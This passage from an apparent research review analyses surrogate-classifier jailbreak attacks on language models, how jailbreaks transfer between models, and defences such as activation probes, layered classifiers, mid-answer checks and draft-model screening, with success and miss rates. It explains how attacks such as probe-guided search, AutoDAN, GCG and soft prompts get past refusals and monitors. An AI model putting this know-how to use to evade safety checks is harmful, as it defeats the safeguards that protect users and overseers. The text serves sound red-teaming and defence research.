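Accuracy also does not measure how well a probe can guide the search. A probe scores well if it can tell a harmful request from an unrelated harmless one. During an attack, every version contains the same harmful request in slightly different words, and the probe has to rank these versions by how likely the model is to refuse them. Suppose a probe gives harmless prompts a refusal probability below 0.1 and all versions of one harmful request a probability between 0.95 and 0.99. Its accuracy is perfect, but it helps the search only if the model is really more likely to answer the version at 0.95 than the version at 0.99, and the test data contain no information about that.

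A surrogate's agreement score is a limited guide to how well attacks on it transfer to the full model. Candidates with 20% of the layers agreed fairly well with the full model on ordinary prompts, but transfer peaked with candidates about three times that size.

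## Whether the results extend to other models

Good results on Llama 2 don't guarantee that anyone could extract an equally good surrogate from a current model, which may be far larger and may reason before it answers. They also don't establish that an input found with one model's surrogate would mislead a different model whose weights are closed. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and left transfer between models to future work.

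### Larger and newer models

Collu and colleagues extended the range of model sizes to 27 billion parameters, but their labels mostly reflect whether a prompt is harmful. They also didn't test the surrogate hypothesis's prediction that inputs crafted to mislead part of the 27-billion-parameter model also mislead the full model.

Larger models do seem to contain the features a surrogate relies on. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues could read harmfulness from early layers in models with up to 70 billion. It would be surprising if a candidate classifier failed completely on an ordinary chat model of that size. But neither result shows how many layers the candidate would need or how well attacks on it would transfer.

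Whether the results extend to another model may depend less on its size than on whether it reasons before answering. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, using 56 jailbreak techniques. The three safest were GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All three reason before they answer, and the researchers credit the reasoning for their safety. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS-20B might either refuse a prompt or comply, its written reasoning largely determines which it does. A classifier that stops at the last prompt token, before this reasoning begins, would therefore seem to miss the most in the open models that are hardest to jailbreak.

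### Attacks carried from one model to another

Collu and colleagues also gave the prompts they developed on each of their three models to the other two. The table shows the range of success rates for each target model across all source models and probe layers.

| Target model | Original jailbreak prompt, no search | AutoDAN run on another model | Probe-guided search run on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
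| Llama, 3B | 34% | 61–66% | 32–81% |
| Qwen, 4B | 4% | 27–34% | 4–50% |
| Qwen, 27B | 0% | 15% | 7–38% |

The search did not improve on the original prompt for the small models. On the larger models, the probe-guided prompts transferred better than AutoDAN's. The results evidently depend heavily on the target model, and a success rate against the Llama model means little without subtracting the third of requests that it would have answered anyway.

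Middle layers often did best when a Qwen model was the source. Collu and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal there is less specific to one model, while later layers are more involved in producing that model's particular answer. The first layer did best when Llama was the source, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Some of the pattern may also arise because first-layer probes on the 27-billion-parameter model rarely produced a prompt that worked even on that model, which left few good prompts to transfer.

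It is also unclear how much the probes contributed to transfer. Reversing the probe's score made almost no difference to success on the two small models, and the researchers didn't check whether prompts from those reversed runs transferred equally well. All three targets had open weights, so the experiment only simulates an attack on a closed model.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) give more reason for caution in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They tested automatically generated attack text of the kind that had transferred to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude in 2023, and found that it transferred poorly and inconsistently across 13 open models. An explanation of transfer therefore also has to account for how often it fails.

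### Shared representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that a jailbreak transfers to another model when it works strongly on the source model and the two models represent text in similar ways. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and the StrongREJECT judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. The strength of a jailbreak is the average of the ten scores, and its success is the highest of them. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a success of 1 but a strength of 0.1.

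To compare two models, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activation at the last token, 80% of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 others with the nearest activations in each model. If *G* and *G*′ are the resulting sets of neighbour links, the similarity of the models is

similarity = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|

where the numerator counts the links that both models have and the denominator counts those that at least one of them has. If the models share 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

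Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor when the two models were very similar, but it could be good or poor when they were dissimilar. Similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

The relationship was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But that group has only six models, three of which are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Models from the same family share training data and methods as well as representations, so a correlation across so few models can't show which of these is responsible.

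The researchers' second experiment partly addresses this problem because they changed the similarity themselves. They trained a model from one family to imitate a model from another, using only harmless prompts. In one of the three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated, even though its training included none of that model's responses to harmful requests.

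This is good evidence that transfer doesn't depend on copying a model's refusals directly. It is weaker evidence that similarity causes transfer, because imitation also changes a model's style and abilities. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at a single layer. Training the same model to imitate an unrelated third model would have been a useful control, since any gain in transfer to the original target would then have to come from something other than imitating that target.

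### Changing the input or changing the activations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) try to explain why text jailbreaks can transfer between language models, while two earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that accept both images and text. They propose that attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations are geometrically aligned.

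Their argument uses two simple networks that compute the same function in different ways. The first converts an input *x* into an activation φ(*x*) and reads it with weights *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

The second transforms the activation with an invertible matrix *Q* and adjusts its weights to compensate:

*g*(*x*) = (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*)

The outputs are equal for every input, so any change to *x* has the same effect on both. If an attacker instead adds a vector *d* to the activation, the first output changes by *w* · *d* and the second by *w* · *Qd*, which may be completely different.

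For example, suppose the first network's activation is (3, 5) and its output is the first number. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (5, 3), and outputs the second one, so both networks output 3. An attack that subtracts 2 from the first number of each activation lowers the first network's output to 1 but leaves the second network's output at 3, because that output doesn't depend on the first number.

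If two models' activations differ by a random rotation *Q*, and each activation contains *H* numbers, the share of the attack's effect that carries over averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*H*. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, like Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 1.6%. The effect goes in the wrong direction half of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

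One experiment tested whether attacks transfer between ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Changes to the images misled the other classifiers about as often as the one under attack, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal activations mostly failed to transfer, though some partly succeeded at the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much.

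For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are learned vectors fed directly into the model that need not correspond to any words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly failed on independently trained models. But they transferred consistently among 13 versions of a single 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for these related versions and below 0.05 for independent models. However, the soft prompts' success on the source models varied a lot between runs, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions.

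Attacks on the input sometimes transfer. In a further experiment, the researchers developed text jailbreaks against two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. A single jailbreak's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across these targets and tended to be higher on models built around the same language model as the source. Gupta and colleagues' proof can't predict this variation, because it assumes two networks that respond identically to every input.

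### Where the surrogate attack fits

The surrogate attack reads a model's activations but produces text. A second model that receives the text computes its own activations, so the attacker doesn't have to match one model's internal coordinates to another's. Under Gupta and colleagues' distinction, this is an attack on the input and could transfer. The surrogate itself couldn't transfer, because its head has learned weights for one model's activations. Collu and colleagues note that their probes have the same limitation.

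The shared-representations account is more useful for predicting when a text attack will work on other models, and the two accounts are compatible because they rely on different kinds of similarity. Angell and colleagues' measure depends only on which prompts lie near one another, so rotating all of a model's activations leaves it unchanged, but does change their cosine similarity to another model's activations. Two models could therefore share every neighbour and still have a cosine similarity near zero. One would then expect text attacks to transfer between them and soft prompts to fail.

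If jailbreak strength matters as much as Angell and colleagues think, inputs found using a surrogate may often transfer badly. The attack searches for inputs that the head classifies as compliance, and an input that barely crosses the boundary might rarely work on another model. Collu and colleagues' search has a related weakness, because it stops as soon as one answer counts as a success. When there are many candidates, the last one tried may be a weak prompt that happened to succeed once. This could explain some of the low transfer rates in their results.

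The search may also exploit a peculiarity of the source model's early layers. Because the surrogate and the full model share those layers, an input found this way could defeat both and still have no effect on a model from another family. High transfer from a surrogate to its own full model is therefore weak evidence that attacks will transfer to other models.

### Models and services

Companies that offer chat models to the public usually add other safeguards, which none of these transfer experiments included. One classifier may check the request before the model receives it, and another may check the answer. Suppose, for example, that an input has a 40% chance of getting past the first classifier, that the model then complies 30% of the time, and that 20% of the resulting answers get past the second classifier. The attack would succeed 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.4% of the time, although it might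 succeed 30% of the time in a test on the model alone.

Safeguards are most useful when they don't all fail on the same inputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) asked frontier models to rate the risk, from 0 to 1, of harmful requests with added text that had lowered a small safety classifier's score from 0.95 to below 0.05. The average rating was 0.74, compared with 0.011 for harmless prompts, apparently because the larger models responded to the harmful request and not the added text. This is encouraging, but the attack had targeted only the small classifier, and a model that rates a request as risky might not refuse it.

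According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, providers now also use activation probes to safeguard deployed frontier models. These probes resemble the surrogate. An attack that misleads the model's refusal decision might also mislead a probe, particularly if the decision and the probe depend on the same signal.

Angell and colleagues favour external classifiers because developers can inspect and update them without retraining the model. They argue that strengthening a model's own refusals can't remove the vulnerability that imitation exposes. That seems plausible, but they didn't test any external classifiers, which also miss some attacks.

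A provider can also monitor accounts. An automated search may need hundreds of attempts, and hundreds of similar harmful requests from one user are easier to notice than a single request. Attackers can avoid most of this risk of detection by developing the attack on an open model, which is why transfer matters to them. If transfer is unreliable, though, they still have to try many inputs on the real service.

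A provider may also replace its model or adjust its filters without notice, so an input that works today may fail next month. A model trained from scratch is likely to differ more from its predecessor than a fine-tuned version would. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a predictor using the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat could identify which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version not used to train the predictor, with an accuracy of around 75% or higher. Accuracy levelled off from about the 15th of the model's 32 layers, close to the depth of the surrogate that worked well on Llama 2. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights secret may therefore be much more exposed to transferred jailbreaks than one whose model is unrelated to any public model.

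## What the finding offers defenders

A company that keeps its model's weights secret can still use them to build a surrogate, while outsiders can't. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues argue that both attackers and defenders can use an extracted classifier, which is plausible for closed models because defenders have better access. However, they give much less evidence for their proposed defences than for their attack.

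### Auditing

Developers test a model's resistance to jailbreaks by attacking it themselves, a practice called red-teaming. A surrogate made of half the layers roughly halves the memory and time an automated attack needs, which would make it more practical to test many versions of a model during training. The lower memory requirement also helps researchers with small budgets. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues needed a data-centre GPU with 40 GB of memory to attack the full models, but they estimate that 20 GB, which some consumer cards have, is enough for half a model. They also suggest that red-teamers use the surrogate's output as instant feedback on each attempt.

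Direct attacks can make a model look safer than it is, which may be the better reason to audit with a surrogate. A developer who had used only direct attacks on Llama 2 would have missed most of the refusal failures that the surrogate attack found.

Surrogates can also give false reassurance. If attacks through a surrogate succeed on 70% of requests for one version of a model and 40% for the next, the new version may be harder to jailbreak, or its surrogate may be a worse approximation. To find out, the developer has to collect fresh labels, train a new head and measure agreement again, which reduces the work that the surrogate saves. A surrogate that stops at the end of the prompt also can't find failures that arise while the model reasons or writes. It therefore seems best suited to frequent checks between full audits.

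### Blocking requests before the model answers

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also suggest using the safety classifier to drop unsafe requests before the model generates any text, but a more faithful surrogate adds less safety.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 900 and answers 100 that contain jailbreaks. A perfect surrogate predicts refusal only for the 900 requests that the model already refuses, so using it as a filter adds no protection. A surrogate that shares 95 of the model's 100 errors would block five of the jailbreaks. A separate detector that misses 30% of harmful requests, with errors independent of the model's, would block about 70 of the 100 jailbreaks, even though it is much worse at predicting the model's decisions.

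The surrogate would still save only a little compute, because refusals are usually short and most requests are harmless. A detector trained on whether requests are harmful is more useful to a defender, though Noirot Ferrand and colleagues had good reason to avoid such labels for their attack. The detector can use the same activations, since Zhou and colleagues found that early layers still recognise jailbreak prompts. But it may share some of the model's errors, particularly on jailbreaks that cause the model to classify a harmful request as harmless.

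### Probes in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published work on detectors of this kind. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's safeguard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout the prompt and the answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, made by fine-tuning the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also examines the exchange. The system then combines their scores:

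*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

A high *z* leads to a refusal. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they only trigger a second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second check, and the whole system flagged only 0.05% for refusal.

The combination works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. On the same exchanges, the probe and classifier together did better than either alone.

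| Safeguard | Compute, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

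The probe clearly reduced the cost, but its effect on security is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, that many attempts would produce 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half of the time by chance.

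Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probes worked best using every layer and got worse with fewer. If signs of harm are spread through the model, a compact classifier is convenient for an attacker but leaves out information a defender could use.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a prompt with 100 harmful tokens that score 5 and 99,900 harmless ones that score −1 has an average of −0.994 and looks harmless. In their tests, such a probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. The probe they selected uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed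 3.0% of the long attacks.

This probe still missed 42.5% of the prompts in an automated red-teaming test, compared with 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier. This may be partly because Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the probe's threshold. They say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. The probes' main advantage is again that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

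### Checking the answer as the model writes

*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes a defence that repeats the safety check during the answer. At regular intervals, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation, including the unfinished answer, and appends the template markers that open the assistant's turn, where the safety signal is clearest. The original answer continues unless the check finds a problem.

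The method has two versions. In the "rethinking" version, which needs no training, the model writes up to 20 more tokens on the copy. If they contain a refusal, the system stops the answer and shows the refusal to the user. The other version applies a linear probe to the activations at the added markers. The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, sampling every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of each answer, for a total of 600,000 examples. Because the labels describe the content rather than the model's decision, the probe can flag an answer that the model would continue.

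The researchers tested the defence by starting the model's answer with harmful text and checking whether each safeguard stopped it. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of harmful text, and false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers stopped, across four datasets | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
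| Training the model to refuse partway through an answer | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The training method in the second row comes from Qi and colleagues, who taught models to recover by training them on examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. The method helped, but it became less effective as the harmful text got longer. The false alarm rates are harder to compare. For the separate classifiers and Any-Depth Alignment, the rates seem to include only alarms from the safeguard itself, so a model that already refuses 14% of these prompts would still do so.

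The probe version also reduced the average success rate of four automated jailbreak attacks on Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%. These attacks targeted the model, not the probe, so the result is weak evidence of how the probe would fare against an attacker who tries to mislead both. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions for 1,000 steps, the probe still stopped more than 99% of answers that began with 100 harmful tokens. On the same test, the refusal rate of the model trained with Qi and colleagues' method fell from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps.

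Each probe check takes about as much computation as generating one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to the computation. Users may still see a few harmful tokens before the system stops an answer, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the checks off. The rethinking version doesn't need access to activations, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even after 500 tokens of harmful text. But it depends on how well aligned the model is, and it did less well on a small DeepSeek model, where the probe still stopped nearly every harmful answer.

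### Screening prompts with small models

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses the transfer of jailbreaks as a warning sign. Before the main model receives a prompt, a tiny "draft" model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 answers to it. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, reads each answer together with the prompt. If it flags at least four answers (more than 15%), the system refuses the request.

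Shared errors help in this design because a draft model that makes the same mistake as the main model writes something harmful, which the classifier can recognise. A surrogate that makes the same mistake predicts compliance and lets the jailbreak through.

Cai and colleagues first measured how often jailbreaks transfer to small models. They created 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three larger models and tried them on six models with at most about a billion parameters. The transfer rate for GCG, the gradient-based method introduced in 2023, reached 88% for some pairs of models. The rate for AutoDAN never exceeded 53% and was mostly below 20%. Harmless prompts almost never led to unsafe answers.

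A jailbreak doesn't have to work on the draft model every time for the system to catch it. If each of the 20 answers is unsafe with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least four are unsafe is

1 − Σ C(20, *k*) *q*ᵏ (1 − *q*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 3

A defender could sample 20 draft answers to each prompt and refuse if at least four look unsafe. If each draft answer to a harmful prompt has a probability *q* of looking unsafe, this rule would catch 13% of harmful prompts with *q* = 10%, 59% with *q* = 20% and 89% with *q* = 30%. Refusing after a single unsafe draft would catch 88% of harmful prompts with *q* = 10%, but would also block about 10% of harmless prompts if each of their drafts had a 0.5% chance of looking unsafe. Real drafts aren't fully independent, so these figures are only a guide.

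The safeguard's results follow the transfer rates. With the smaller draft model, it let through 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG but less than 8% for AutoDAN. When Llama Guard 2 instead read the main model's finished answer, the safeguard's average reduction relative to it was 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.65 points. Because no reduction can exceed 100%, such a wide spread around so low an average implies that the safeguard let through more jailbreaks than Llama Guard 2 in at least one of the six combinations of attack and model.

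Speed is a clearer advantage. The safeguard took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to reject a jailbreak. Letting Llama 3 70B finish its answer to an AutoDAN prompt and then checking that answer took 101.6 seconds on the researchers' single GPU. A commercial service would presumably answer much faster, so the gap would be smaller.

The safeguard accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone. These were ordinary questions about writing, reasoning and general knowledge, so the result is weak evidence of how the safeguard handles harmless requests that sound dangerous. Blocking 2% of ordinary prompts would also be a lot for a large service; Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Cai and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle to mislead the main model without also affecting the draft model, partly because the two have different vocabularies, but they did not test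 such an attack.

### Retraining the layers that decide

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by searching for inputs that fool it and training it on those inputs with the correct labels. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over *x*′ near *x* of loss(θ; *x*′, *y*)]

where *x* is a training prompt, *x*′ is an altered version and *y* is the correct label. The inner search is expensive because the developer has to repeat it throughout training. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues propose confining the process to the safety classifier, so that both the search and the training involve fewer layers.

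This proposed defence has not been tested. Because the surrogate's head isn't part of the model, training might make the early layers produce a more robust signal for the head while the later layers keep using a different one. The surrogate would then resist attacks but the full model would not, and this failure would be easy to miss. The later layers also rely on the early ones for everything else the model does, so changing the early layers could damage its other abilities.

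*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) tested separately trained safety components on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training, and left the base model unchanged. One version was at least as safe as a conventionally fine-tuned model and kept substantially more of the base model's general abilities. This suggests that developers can confine safety training to part of a system, but the experiment used ordinary rather than adversarial safety training. One design also copied and trained the model's final layers, whereas a surrogate consists of its first layers.

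Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also consider the opposite approach of training the model so that its safety decision takes up more layers, which might stop attackers with limited memory or time. But if the classifier originally occupies a share *s* of the layers, spreading it over the whole model multiplies the resources an attacker needs by only about 1/*s*. For a classifier that takes up half of the model, the attacker would need roughly twice the resources, which a determined attacker could probably manage.

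They concede that this would also delay detection, because a detector would have to wait for the end of the enlarged classifier. Detection would still come before the first word of the answer, but the delay would remove most of the computational saving from stopping early. A spread-out decision would also be harder to protect during later training, since Li and colleagues' method of freezing the safety layers works only if there are few such layers. However, attacks on the largest surrogates transferred less well, so a deeper decision might make attacks less successful as well as more computationally demanding. That depends on why transfer declined, which remains unclear.

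### Disclosure and access

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues acknowledge that their results offer "potential vectors for developing more effective attacks on alignment". They describe the likely user as a red-teamer auditing a model, and they have released their code.

Publication probably adds little risk from people who run open models. Anyone with the weights can already weaken refusals by fine-tuning the model or, as Arditi and colleagues showed, by intervening on its refusal direction. The risk is greater for a company that offers an unmodified open model as a service, because an attacker can study an identical copy in private. Warning developers before publication, as security researchers do with software flaws, would only partly help such a company. Its developers could add safeguards around the model, but nobody can recall or repair copies that others have downloaded.

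Extracting a surrogate classifier requires the model's weights, so most attackers cannot do it with a closed model. Independent testers cannot either, unless they get access to the weights or the developer agrees to run the tests and share the results.
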